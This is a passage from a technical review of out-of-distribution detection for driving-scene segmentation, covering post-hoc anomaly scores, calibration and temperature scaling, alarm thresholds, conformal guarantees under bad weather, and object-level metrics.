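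RbA shows that such losses are avoidable. Nayal and colleagues fine-tuned only 0.21% of the network's parameters, in the two parts that predict the masks and their classes. They trained for 2,000 steps on Cityscapes images, some of which contained a pasted COCO object. Detection improved on both datasets, and mIoU fell by only 0.05 points.

Predictions can differ even when mIoU is almost identical. Because mIoU averages over 19 classes, a drop of nearly one point in a single class would lower it by only 0.05, and gains in other classes could offset larger losses. The average gives little reassurance if the affected class is "person". A manufacturer would have to check each class separately, and probably individual scenes as well, whereas a post-hoc score makes this check unnecessary.

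According to *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2022), RPL keeps the boundaries between the known classes fixed while it learns to detect outliers, so segmentation suffers "minimal degradation". This weakens the argument that accurate outlier detection requires less accurate segmentation of the known classes. RPL's main disadvantage is that, unlike post-hoc scoring, it needs training and outlier images. For a company that can accept both requirements, it is a stronger option than any post-hoc score tested on the same DeepLabv3+.

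The paper treats false alarms as a separate problem that affects every detector. With a weak post-hoc score, false alarms can outweigh the benefit of leaving the predictions unchanged. Jung and colleagues found this with MSP and MaxLogit, which both lowered mIoU.

### SupLID on retrained networks

Post-hoc scoring can also be applied to networks retrained with outlier exposure, because they still produce logits and features. Udayangani and colleagues applied SupLID to four retrained networks, starting from each network's usual score. One of them, BE-OE, balances the outlier training between frequent and rare types of object. The results in the table are averages over the public images of five datasets.

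| Network | AP without SupLID | AP with SupLID | FPR95 without SupLID | FPR95 with SupLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeepLabv3+ | 31.4% | 45.4% | 40.3% | 33.3% |
| BE-OE | 50.9% | 64.9% | 23.1% | 19.0% |
| PEBAL | 52.1% | 70.8% | 19.1% | 16.1% |
| MetaOOD | 75.0% | 77.4% | 16.0% | 15.1% |
| RPL | 84.0% | 84.9% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

SupLID still helps some retrained networks considerably, but most of the gain in average AP for PEBAL and BE-OE comes from a single dataset. On the 30 public images of the SMIYC obstacle track, SupLID raised PEBAL's AP from 10.5% to 77.7%, which accounts for more than 13 of the 19 points gained on average. PEBAL's AP also rose on the official test, from 5.0% to 56.8%, but its FPR95 there fell only from 12.7% to 11.5%.

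SupLID often made results worse on both Fishyscapes datasets, where the retrained networks were already good. It raised BE-OE's FPR95 from 1.2% to 4.0% on Fishyscapes Static and from 2.9% to 8.8% on Lost and Found. It also raised RPL's FPR95 on Lost and Found from 2.5% to 4.1%. Udayangani and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all the networks, which is true of average AP but not of every dataset or of FPR95.

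RPL's performance may already be close to its limit. SupLID makes RPL's detections more complete on the hidden anomaly track, raising component F1 from 30.1% to 36.5%. But the simpler NNGuide score, with an average AP of 84.8% and FPR95 of 5.8% on the RPL network, performs practically the same as SupLID on those two metrics.

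## What poor calibration does to a post-hoc score

Post-hoc OOD scoring does not correct a frozen segmenter's miscalibration. A small extra step after training can calibrate the network before the OOD score is computed, but whether this helps depends on the score and on how the confidence values are wrong.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence, it should label 90% correctly. If it labels only 75% of them correctly, it is overconfident.

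The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch in one number. It sorts *n* pixels into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the pixels:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here is an example with 1,000 pixels in three bins:

| Pixels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
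|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 4.5% |
| 100 | 45% | 50% | 5 points | 0.5% |

The ECE is 8.0%. The network is underconfident in the last bin, but this gap still adds to the ECE, which uses the absolute value of each gap.

Underconfidence on some images can also cancel overconfidence on others when ECE is computed over all their pixels together. Suppose a network labels every pixel with 80% confidence, and is right 90% of the time by day and 70% by night. Over equal numbers of day and night pixels, its accuracy is 80% and its ECE is zero, although its confidence is ten points too low by day and ten points too high by night. Wang, Gong and Wang (2022), in *On Calibrating Semantic Segmentation Models*, compute ECE for each image and average the results, which would give 10% here. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability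 in Semantic Segmentation*, prove that lowering the ECE of two sets of images separately can raise the ECE of the two sets combined. If recalibration left the network five points overconfident both by day and by night, ECE would fall from 10% to 5% on each set, but rise from zero to 5% on the combined set.

An ECE measured on labelled Cityscapes pixels describes only the known classes. No known class is correct for an unknown object such as a deer, so accuracy on its pixels is zero and any confidence is too high.

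### Why recalibration can leave detection unchanged

AUROC, AP and FPR95 depend only on the order in which a score ranks the pixels. Let *g* be a strictly increasing function, so that g(a) > g(b) whenever a > b. If a detector replaces every score *s* with g(s), each pixel keeps its place in the ranking. A threshold of g(δ) on the new scores flags exactly the same pixels as δ did on the old ones, so every point on the ROC and precision-recall curves stays where it was, and so do all three measures. (A threshold that someone fixed beforehand would have to move with the scores.)

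Suppose a network's accuracy is always the square of its confidence, so that it is right for 81% of the pixels it labels with 90% confidence and 36% of those it labels with 60% confidence. Squaring every confidence would calibrate this network perfectly, but MSP would detect unknown objects no better or worse than before.

The function has to be strictly increasing and the same for every pixel. Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration*, show what happens otherwise with a classifier that sorts tumours into malignant and benign. If 70% of its "malignant" predictions and 80% of its "benign" ones are right, assigning a confidence of 70% to every malignant prediction and 80% to every benign one gives good calibration scores, but clear and doubtful cases within each class then have the same confidence. The paper uses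 the term "refinement" for how well confidence separates right from wrong predictions, and reports that common calibration methods often reduce it.

### Perfect calibration with useless detection

MSP treats low confidence as a sign of an unknown object, but good calibration on known classes does not constrain a network's confidence on unknown ones. The three hypothetical networks below illustrate this.

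| Network | Known pixels | Unknown pixels | ECE on known pixels | AUROC of MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half at 90% confidence, 90% of them right; half at 60%, 60% of them right | All at 99% confidence | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Same as network 1 | All at 40% confidence | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | All at 99% confidence, 70% of them right | All at 95% confidence | 29% | 100% |

Networks 1 and 2 behave identically on every known pixel, so no test on known classes can distinguish them, but one ranks every unknown pixel below all the known ones and the other ranks them perfectly. Network 3 is badly overconfident but still a perfect detector, because its confidence drops slightly on unknown objects. Real networks lie between these extremes. The example shows only that detection performance cannot be inferred from a low ECE.

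The link is even weaker for energy and MaxLogit. ECE depends only on probabilities, so adding a different constant to each pixel's logits could put the energy scores in any order without changing ECE. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) mapped the log-sum-exp of the logits for two real segmenters and found that it varies across the image. They argue that a calibration method should ignore this offset because it carries no information about the predicted probabilities, but they acknowledge that it may be useful for OOD detection. Several standard calibration methods depend on the offset, and removing that dependence improved calibration in most of the paper's comparisons.

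### What a single temperature does to each score

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single T, usually chosen to minimise loss on held-out labelled images. An overconfident network gets a T above 1, which lowers the confidence of every prediction. Scaling does not change the predicted classes, so ECE can improve while mIoU stays the same, as *DA-Cal* (2026) points out for segmenters that must work in a new domain.

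The effect on detection follows from the formulas. **MaxLogit** keeps its ranking, because dividing every largest logit *m* by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Standardised max logits (SML), which compare *m* with the average for the predicted class, do not change at all if the user computes the class statistics again from the scaled logits. The mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor as *m*, so T cancels:

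(m/T − μ_c/T) / (σ_c/T) = (m − μ_c) / σ_c

With the old statistics, the formula would compare scaled logits with unscaled averages, and the ranking could change.

**MSP** depends on how far each other class lies behind the top one. If gₖ = m − ℓₖ is that gap for class k, the highest probability is

maxₖ pₖ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gₖ / T))

where the sum runs over all classes except the top one. With two classes there is only one gap, and a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature, so the ranking cannot change. With three or more classes, T also determines how much the distant classes count in relation to the runner-up, and the order can reverse.

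Pixels A and B from the earlier comparison of output scores show this. A has logits of (4, 3, −5), so its gaps are 1 and 9. B has logits of (4, 2, 2), so both its gaps are 2.

| Quantity | T = 1: A | T = 1: B | More suspicious | T = 4: A | T = 4: B | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 4 | 4 | Tie | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.731 | 0.787 | A | 0.531 | 0.452 | B |
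| Log-sum-exp of the scaled logits | 4.31 | 4.24 | B | 1.63 | 1.79 | A |

At T = 1, A's close runner-up makes it the less confident pixel. At T = 4, the higher temperature has brought B's two alternatives close enough that together they outweigh A's single one. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.45. At very low temperatures, MSP ranks pixels by the gap to the runner-up alone. At very high ones, it ranks them by how far the largest logit lies above the average of all the logits, which is 3.33 for A and 1.33 for B. (Entropy can reverse as well. B has the higher entropy at T = 1, but A has the higher entropy at T = 0.5.)

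**Energy** also ranks A and B differently at different temperatures. The log-sum-exp of the scaled logits equals m/T − log maxₖ pₖ, where m is the largest logit and the probability is taken at the same temperature. Because A and B have the same largest logit, energy always ranks them in the opposite order from MSP. The original energy formula also multiplies by T, which doesn't affect the ranking. Energy's ranking approaches that of MaxLogit as T falls towards zero and that of the average logit as T grows very large.

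This applies only if the software computes the score from the scaled logits. It can also use the original logits, and then calibration doesn't affect the score. Temperature scaling doesn't change the features either, so the distances between feature vectors stay the same.

The best temperature for calibration need not be the best one for detection. T = 4 helps MSP if A lies on an ordinary boundary and B on an unknown object, but hurts it if A is the unknown one. Fitting T on known classes does not establish which case is more common. ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000 is an extreme example. With ten classes whose logits lie within 20 of each other, no confidence can exceed about 10.2%, so an accurate classifier would be severely underconfident. ODIN still detected unknown images much better than MSP in Liang and colleagues' experiments, although its image perturbation also contributed.

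A system can therefore use one temperature for the confidence it reports and another for its OOD score. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) fits one temperature to calibrate an image classifier and sets another to 0.1 to detect unknown images.

### Three faults and what can repair them

Overconfidence can take quite different forms, and the simplest is confidence that is too high everywhere by roughly the same factor. If a network's logits are all twice as large as they should be, dividing them by a temperature of T = 2 fully corrects its calibration. MaxLogit and refitted SML rank pixels equally well before and after this correction. The oversized logits can distort the rankings from MSP, entropy and energy, but the same division removes the distortion.

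Logits can also differ in scale between predicted classes, which a single temperature cannot correct. SML's per-class standardisation largely solves this if each class has enough training pixels.

Calibration methods that rescale each class separately address a similar problem but can change the labels. Vector scaling, for example, replaces each logit ℓₖ with aₖℓₖ + bₖ. If a is 0.7 for road and 1 for the other classes, and every b is zero, pixel A's logits change from (4, 3, −5) to (2.8, 3, −5), and its label changes from road to pavement. This breaks the second condition for a post-hoc method. Kirscher and colleagues found that such changes occur along the borders of brain tumours and can make the segmentation worse. Part of the reason is that segmenters are often trained with a loss that rewards overlap between the predicted and true regions, whereas calibration methods usually minimise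 only a per-pixel loss. Small calibration sets add a risk of overfitting.

Vector scaling and its more general form, matrix scaling, reduce to temperature scaling if they must keep the order of the classes. The paper therefore introduces calibrators that have separate parameters for different classes but can still keep the original labels. SML has a simpler way to avoid changing the labels, which is to standardise only the score.

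Temperature scaling cannot separate an unknown object from known pixels that have the same logits. Suppose a pixel on a dog has logits of (12, 2, 1) and the network labels it road with more than 99.9% confidence. Raising the temperature to T = 2 lowers its confidence to 98.9%, but does the same to every real road pixel with those logits. Any score that uses only a pixel's logits gives the dog pixel and the road pixels the same value. Separating them requires other information, such as their features, which may also overlap.

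These faults can occur together. Temperature scaling may then make the reliability figures look much better without changing where the dangerous objects rank.

### Temperatures that vary across the image

Local temperature scaling gives each pixel its own temperature. A small calibration network predicts a map of positive temperatures from the image and the segmenter's logits, and the method divides each pixel's logits by that pixel's temperature. The labels stay the same because all the logits of a pixel share one divisor. But the divisor differs between pixels, so the pixel ranking can change for every output score, including MaxLogit. For example, two pixels with the logits of B have the same confidence under a global temperature, but if the calibration network assigns T = 1 to one and T = 4 to the other, their confidences are 78.7% and 45.2%.

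This can help detection if unfamiliar regions tend to get high temperatures. It also makes the score depend on newly trained weights, so the method is a post-hoc addition to a segmenter rather than a post-hoc score in the narrow sense.

Wang and colleagues propose a simpler variant called selective scaling, which uses only two temperatures. It works in three steps:

1. Train a binary classifier, the selector, to predict whether the segmenter's label for a pixel is right or wrong.
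2. Divide the logits of pixels that are probably wrong by a temperature T₁ above 1, which lowers their confidence.
3. Leave the other pixels at T₂ = 1, or use a lower value if the network is underconfident on them.

A better selector allows a higher T₁, because with a weak selector a high T₁ would lower the confidence of many correct predictions. In experiments on several datasets, selective scaling consistently calibrated segmenters better than the other methods tested, including on images from new domains.

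They computed expected calibration error (ECE) separately for wrong and correct predictions, and they focus on the wrong ones because their ECE was much higher. Part of this difference is built into the measure, because accuracy is always 0% among wrong predictions and 100% among correct ones. A perfectly calibrated network with 80% confidence everywhere would therefore have an ECE of 80% on its wrong predictions and 20% on its correct ones. The comparison shows where low confidence would be most useful, but it is weak evidence about what causes miscalibration.

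How selective scaling treats an unknown object depends on whether the selector has learned to recognise the object's label as wrong. Every label on an unknown object is wrong, so a selector that recognised all errors would also flag every unknown object. But the selector learns from errors among known classes, such as pavement labelled as road, and an obstacle in the middle of the lane may look nothing like those. The experiments measure calibration, so they do not show how often the selector catches such an object.

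### Calibration of Cityscapes segmenters in new conditions

De Jorge and colleagues ran the most extensive test of these questions for segmentation. They compared older ResNet-based networks with four newer families: the transformers SETR, Segmenter and SegFormer, and the convolutional ConvNeXt. All were trained on Cityscapes and tested on Cityscapes, IDD (streets in and around Hyderabad and Bangalore) and ACDC (fog, rain, snow and night). The main experiments count only the 19 Cityscapes classes, so they test the effect of covariate shift, not of unknown objects.

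The table shows results for four of the networks. Each cell gives mIoU, then ECE, both in per cent.

| Network | Cityscapes | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.4 / 0.7 | 57.5 / 5.2 | 47.5 / 19.5 |
| Segmenter | 76.2 / 0.8 | 62.0 / 4.1 | 63.2 / 18.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.6 / 0.8 | 65.7 / 5.3 | 60.6 / 20.1 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 80.9 / 1.9 | 62.5 / 6.5 | 59.4 / 21.4 |

On ACDC, Segmenter's mIoU is almost 16 points higher than ResNet-50's, but its ECE is only 0.9 points lower. In bad weather, the newer networks are much more accurate but hardly better calibrated.

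The paper's headline figure is a roughly 40-fold rise in relative ECE from Cityscapes to ACDC, which compares every network with the best-calibrated one on Cityscapes. When each of the four networks in the table is compared with its own ECE on Cityscapes, the increase is 11- to 29-fold. An ECE near 20% is serious under either baseline.

More accurate networks also aren't always better calibrated. Wang and colleagues found that larger SegFormer networks segmented better but had a higher ECE. Larger image crops and averaging over several image sizes improved both segmentation and calibration. De Jorge and colleagues saw no clear relation between mIoU and ECE across their networks.

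A temperature fitted on Cityscapes improved calibration on Cityscapes but brought little relative improvement on IDD and ACDC. This is expected, because the temperature reflects the network's accuracy on clear days and stays the same when accuracy drops at night. Calibrating with images from all three datasets helped considerably, but this requires labelled images of the new conditions.

The team also grouped the Cityscapes calibration images into 16 clusters by their features, fitted one temperature to each cluster, and gave each test image the temperature of its closest cluster. This improved calibration in new conditions only slightly, probably because the Cityscapes images show sunny German streets and none of the clusters resembles a snowy night. Local temperature scaling worked much better, especially on ACDC. For some networks, local scaling trained only on Cityscapes gave a lower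 ECE on ACDC than a global temperature fitted on ACDC itself. On Cityscapes, the single global temperature still worked best.

### Detecting foreign images and detecting unknown objects

The same study tested OOD detection, but mainly for whole images. It averaged the network's confidence over all pixels and used that score to tell Cityscapes images from those of IDD and ACDC. More accurate segmenters did worse at this, and the small ResNet-18 backbone did best.

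This result provides little evidence about unknown objects. A segmenter that still recognises cars in fog should stay confident, which makes foggy images harder to tell from clear ones. Weak detection of new conditions can therefore be a side effect of robustness. It is still a concern, because all the networks were also far too confident on ACDC.

Local temperature scaling and clustered temperatures both mildly improved whole-image detection, even though the clustered temperatures had barely improved calibration in the new conditions. De Jorge and colleagues explain that foreign images tended to fall into clusters with higher temperatures. These temperatures were wrong for calibration, but they helped detection because it only requires foreign images to have lower confidence than familiar ones.

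A test in an appendix is closer to the task of finding unknown objects. It measures how well confidence separates pixels of the 19 Cityscapes classes from pixels of IDD classes outside that set, such as auto-rickshaws, billboards, guard rails and bridges. AUROC was roughly 70% to 80% and varied much less between networks than on whole images, where it ranged from about 40% to 100%.

Mask2Former was the best detector of these unknown regions. It also had the highest mIoU on all three datasets, so the rule that more accurate segmenters detect worse, which held for images, does not hold for regions. Its calibration on Cityscapes was poor, so a user who chose among these segmenters by their ECE on that dataset would have passed it over.

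Maps of the local temperatures show high values on some auto-rickshaws, billboards and bridges, and also on odd-looking examples of known classes. This suggests that local scaling could help find unknown objects, but a few example images are much weaker evidence than the measured improvement on whole images.

### Recent evidence on whether better calibration improves detection

Most of the newer experiments use image classifiers, and many retrain the network. They show what can happen when calibration improves, but a user with a frozen segmenter cannot directly apply their methods.

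Calibration can improve without improving detection. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 with a penalty for mismatches between confidence and accuracy. The penalty lowered ECE by more than 20% for an ordinary network and by 50% for a Bayesian one, which averages over many possible sets of weights. Neither became better at separating CIFAR-100 from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs of other objects. Training the networks to be uncertain on unlabelled OOD images drastically improved detection but worsened performance on known classes. A selector that rejected images with doubtful calibration reconciled the two aims, but only when it rejected about half of the known images.

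Ray and Srivastava report a similar mismatch between calibration and detection across methods. Their classifier had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10, at 1.0%, but its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images was 80.2%. A hyperbolic classifier, which represents images in a curved space, reached 86.1% with an ECE above 4%. The comparison is not well controlled, because their method uses features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and the others do not.

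In other work, calibration and OOD detection improve together. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the training loss so that a network's confidence depends on how far an image's features lie from the boundaries between classes. They compared this loss, ELogitNorm, with ordinary training and LogitNorm, an earlier method that divides the logits by their vector length. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with MSP as the OOD score. The ECE column gives the lowest value across three ways of scaling the logits.

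| Training | ECE | FPR95, similar unknown images | FPR95, dissimilar unknown images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3% | 48.2% | 31.7% |
| LogitNorm | 4.1% | 29.3% | 13.8% |
| ELogitNorm | 1.8% | 26.5% | 13.7% |

ELogitNorm lowered both ECE and false alarms compared with ordinary training. LogitNorm reduced false alarms almost as much, but its ECE was slightly worse than that of ordinary training. The better detection is therefore more likely to come from the change in the network's logits and features than from the lower ECE. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, however, ELogitNorm made detection of similar unknown images worse, raising FPR95 from 54.8% to 59.5%.

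Temperature scaling, which needs no retraining, also helped in one test. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as the unknown images. Temperature scaling lowered FPR95 from 30.5% to 22.2% and raised AUROC from 95.9% to 97.0%. This fits the derivation above, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and temperature can change the order of pixel or image scores when there are more than two. Label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme confidence, lowered AUROC to 92.6% in the same test.

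MMCE, a calibration penalty, did best of the plain calibration methods in that comparison, reducing FPR95 to 12.1%. Huang's penalty is of the same type but did not help detection. The two studies used different known classes and unknown images, and pictures of house numbers are much easier to tell from CIFAR-10 images than TinyImageNet images are from CIFAR-100 images. A calibration method that helps with one kind of unknown image may therefore not help with another.

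The experiments with Energy-Aware NECO add a little recent evidence for segmentation. Zhang and colleagues found only a limited gap between their segmenter's confidence and its accuracy, but energy alone still separated unknown pixels only moderately well. In preliminary tests on the driving dataset MUAD, an ensemble had a lower ECE than a single network. But on the smaller subset used for the main experiments, the ensemble's entropy ranked unknown pixels slightly worse than the single network's energy did. The two comparisons use different images and different scores, so they cannot isolate the effect of calibration. A cleaner test would keep the segmenter, the score and the unknown objects the same and change only the temperature.

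## Setting an alarm threshold without examples of unknown objects

A score map produces alarms only after someone chooses a threshold δ. Reporting FPR95 hides this choice, because it uses the threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels. Finding that threshold requires labelled examples of unknown objects. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anomaly detection in reinforcement learning, also takes its threshold from the anomalous scores, but a deployed detector needs one threshold chosen in advance.

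*Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that only a narrow range of thresholds gave accurate outlines of unknown objects, even when the scores came from a network retrained on outliers.

### A quantile of the scores on known data

Without examples of unknown objects, users usually set the threshold δ from known data alone. They run the segmenter on validation images, collect the scores of the known pixels, and choose δ so that, for example, 99% of those scores lie below it. On new images of the same kind, the detector should then falsely flag about 1% of the known pixels.

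Setting the threshold δ on known data controls false alarms but not missed objects. As *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) explains, known data is enough to choose a tolerable false alarm rate, but weighing false alarms against misses requires OOD data. If every unknown pixel scores below δ, the detector misses them all, and this failure doesn't show up on the validation images.

*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* shows that the share of unknown pixels missed can vary widely between scores. The study set thresholds for several post-hoc scores on the same mouse liver segmenter, using quantiles of the scores on known tissue. With thresholds that accepted 99.8% of known pixels, energy missed 46% of the unknown pixels, MSP 70% and KL matching 98%. The Mahalanobis distance missed 1%, with a threshold that accepted 98.6% of known pixels. All four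 thresholds had met the same limit on missed anomalies during validation, but the validation set contained no unknown tissue.

The Mahalanobis detector also flagged 28.1% of the known diseased tissue as unknown. Diseased and healthy tissue had very different score ranges, so a single threshold did not suit both. Separate quantile thresholds for each predicted class reduced this error to 3.6% but raised the share of missed unknown pixels from 1.0% to 10.6%. Some of that change may come from the choice of quantile, which was 99.6% for the per-class thresholds.

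Setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores on normal images still requires choosing the quantile. *Looking at the whole picture* (2021) tested several percentiles as thresholds for anomaly segmentation and concluded that finding the best one required anomalous images. Choosing a quantile means choosing a false alarm rate, which is easier to interpret than a score threshold but no easier to optimise.

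### Why most flagged pixels can be false alarms

The earlier example of a 2,000-pixel obstacle follows a general formula. If unknown objects fill a share π of the image, and the detector catches a share r of their pixels and falsely flags a share f of the known ones, then

precision = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

A 2,048 by 1,024 image has 2,097,152 pixels, so an object that fills 0.5% of it covers about 10,500. A detector that catches 95% of the object's pixels correctly flags about 10,000. The table shows how many false alarms come with these correct detections.

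| Known pixels falsely flagged | Number of false alarms | Share of flagged pixels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 17.8% | 371,000 | 2.6% |
| 2% | 42,000 | 19% |
| 0.48% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2,100 | 83% |

The first row uses the FPR95 of the energy score on the public images of Fishyscapes Static. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false alarm rate about 37 times lower.

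Ordinary driving is harder still because most images contain no unknown object. If one image in 100 contains one, about 0.24% of flagged pixels belong to an unknown object at a false alarm rate of 2%. Benchmarks do not show this effect when every test image contains an anomaly, as in the SMIYC anomaly track.

### What bad weather does to a fixed threshold

A threshold set at a quantile of known-object scores flags the intended share of known pixels only while the distribution of those scores stays the same. If the scores of known pixels in clear weather follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.05 flags 2% of them. If fog then raises every score by 1, the same threshold flags about 15%, or roughly 300,000 pixels per image. If the scores of unknown objects also rise by 1, the ranking stays the same, so AUROC, AP and FPR95 do not change.

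In practice, the ranking often gets worse too. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) added artificial smog, colour shifts and blur to Fishyscapes Static and found that detectors tended to give known objects high scores. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected 468 real photographs of anomalies, 218 of them in adverse weather, for its ComsAmy benchmark. *ClimaOoD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generated 1,200 test images with a diffusion model. The table compares FPR95 in the three studies.

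| Test images | Detector | Clear or original | Adverse or corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Energy | 17.8% | 89.9% |
| Fishyscapes Static | PEBAL | 1.5% | 97.2% |
| ComsAmy | MSP | 68.3% | 83.1% |
| ComsAmy | RPL | 43.6% | 61.4% |
| ClimaOoD | Average of four methods | 7.8% | 11.0% |

PEBAL's result shows that outlier training does not prevent this problem. The effect is much smaller in ClimaOoD, possibly because generated weather is easier than real weather. The choice of detectors cannot explain the whole difference, since RPL is one of the four methods averaged there. The clear and adverse ComsAmy photographs also show different places and objects, so weather may not explain all of the increase.

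The studies differ on which conditions are worst. The two retrained networks that Xia and colleagues examined by weather type performed fairly well at night and in frost and fog, but poorly in rain, blizzards and sandstorms. In ClimaOoD, the largest losses occurred at night and in tunnels. Results also depend on the network. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) tested two segmenters at several fog levels and found one more robust.

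The FPR95 figures in the table are all calculated with a new threshold for each set of images, so they measure how much harder it becomes to separate known from unknown pixels, not how many false alarms a clear-weather threshold would cause. SMIYC is little help in estimating those false alarms, because Chan and colleagues left 85 images of night scenes and extreme weather out of their experiments.

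Gao, Yan and He's ATTA adapts the network to each test image. It adjusts the normalisation layers if the image looks unfamiliar, then updates the final classification block. With PEBAL, it lowered FPR95 on the corrupted images from 97.2% to 2.9%, although the team had chosen ATTA's settings on those same images. With the energy score, it lowered FPR95 on RoadAnomaly only from 70.2% to 62.6%. ATTA is not post-hoc, because it changes the weights and can change the predicted classes.

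One part of ATTA could work with a frozen network. It fits two normal distributions to the scores in each image and sets that image's threshold where they cross. This assumes that the higher group of scores belongs to unknown objects, but in an image without any, that group may contain pixels from known classes that are hard to classify.

### Conformal thresholds and exchangeability

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to the quantile. The user sorts the scores of n known examples from lowest to highest and takes the one at position

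⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the threshold, where ε is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, use this rule for robot control. With 99 examples and an ε of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. A new known example is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. *iDECODe* (2022) uses the same principle to bound the probability of a false OOD detection.

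The guarantee requires **exchangeability**, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new one doesn't change their joint probability. This is weaker than independence, but a user can easily violate it by treating pixels as separate examples. The natural unit is the image, because pixels in one photograph share the same street and lighting. Two million of them therefore provide far less information than two million separate scenes.

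For instance, a user could take the highest known-pixel score in each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images. With an ε of 5%, the threshold is the 476th smallest of these values. At most 5% of new images from the same source should then contain even one falsely flagged pixel. Such a strict threshold may miss many unknown objects.

Conformal risk control bounds an average error instead. With a loss between 0 and 1 for each image, the threshold must satisfy

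n/(n + 1) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the average loss on the calibration images and α is the permitted level. If the loss is the share of known pixels falsely flagged, 500 images and an α of 2% require an average of at most 1.8% on the calibration images. The small safety margin accounts for the limited sample.

In segmentation, the loss is more often the share of target pixels the system misses, as in *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026). The same method could bound the share of unknown pixels missed, but the calibration images would then have to include labelled unknown objects.

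Very low false alarm rates also require a lot of data. At ten images per second, one false alarm per hour is one in every 36,000 images. The conformal quantile needs at least 35,999 calibration images for that rate, and consecutive video frames are too similar to count as separate examples.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. *Calibrate Once, Grow the Vocabulary* (2026) applies conformal risk control to segmentation with an open list of classes. One model's error in bathroom scenes was 20.7%, more than twice the permitted level. A detector could similarly meet its overall limit while raising frequent false alarms in tunnels.

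### Why changing conditions break the guarantee

If a user calibrates on clear days and then drives in fog, the new images come from a different distribution. Their scores tend to rank near the top of the calibration scores, so the counting argument fails. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this with tissue images. The guarantee held on test data from the original source but failed on data from a new domain, and also when only the mix of classes changed.

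Calibrating a separate threshold for each condition can restore the guarantee, but it can also cause many false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) tested this with a frozen detector of known objects such as cars, which was allowed to miss 20% of them. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% at night. Thresholds calibrated for night brought the misses back to 20%, but caused 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

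For an OOD score, the trade-off would be reversed. A separate, higher threshold for fog would restore the false alarm rate, but the detector would miss more unknown objects. Changing the threshold cannot restore the separation between the scores of known and unknown objects that was lost in the fog. The system must also recognise the current weather, and the camera-based estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not reliably isolate fog.

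Correcting for an unknown shift is harder still. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), a user must estimate how far the shift moves the error rate from its target and then reduce that gap. *ASAT* (2025) updates both the score and the threshold using human feedback during operation. This limits false alarms and gradually supplies the missing examples of unknown objects, but a person has to label them. The method's guarantee also assumes that the kinds of unknown objects stay the same, and the paper leaves covariate shift to future work.

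### From flagged pixels to objects

A vehicle brakes for objects rather than individual pixels, so the arrangement of the flagged pixels matters. The same 42,000 false positives could form one large patch or hundreds of small ones. Chan and colleagues' component F1 score therefore compares connected regions, using two measures of overlap.

**Segment overlap (sIoU)** measures how well the detector finds a real object. It divides the number of correctly flagged object pixels by the combined area of the object and every predicted component that touches it, excluding pixels that belong to other real objects. **Component precision (PPV)** is the share of a predicted component that lies on real unknown objects.

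An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a limit τ. A predicted component counts as a false alarm if its PPV is τ or less. With TP objects found, FN missed and FP false components,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

The benchmark averages F1 over 11 values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75.

Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels. The detector flags two regions that overlap it. One covers 200 pixels of the object, and the other covers 300 pixels of the object and 100 of the road. The detector also flags a shadow elsewhere. The sIoU is 500/1,100, or 0.45. At τ = 0.25, the detector has found one object and raised one false alarm, so F1 is 67%. At τ = 0.5, the object counts as missed and F1 is zero. The average F1 over all 11 limits is 30%.

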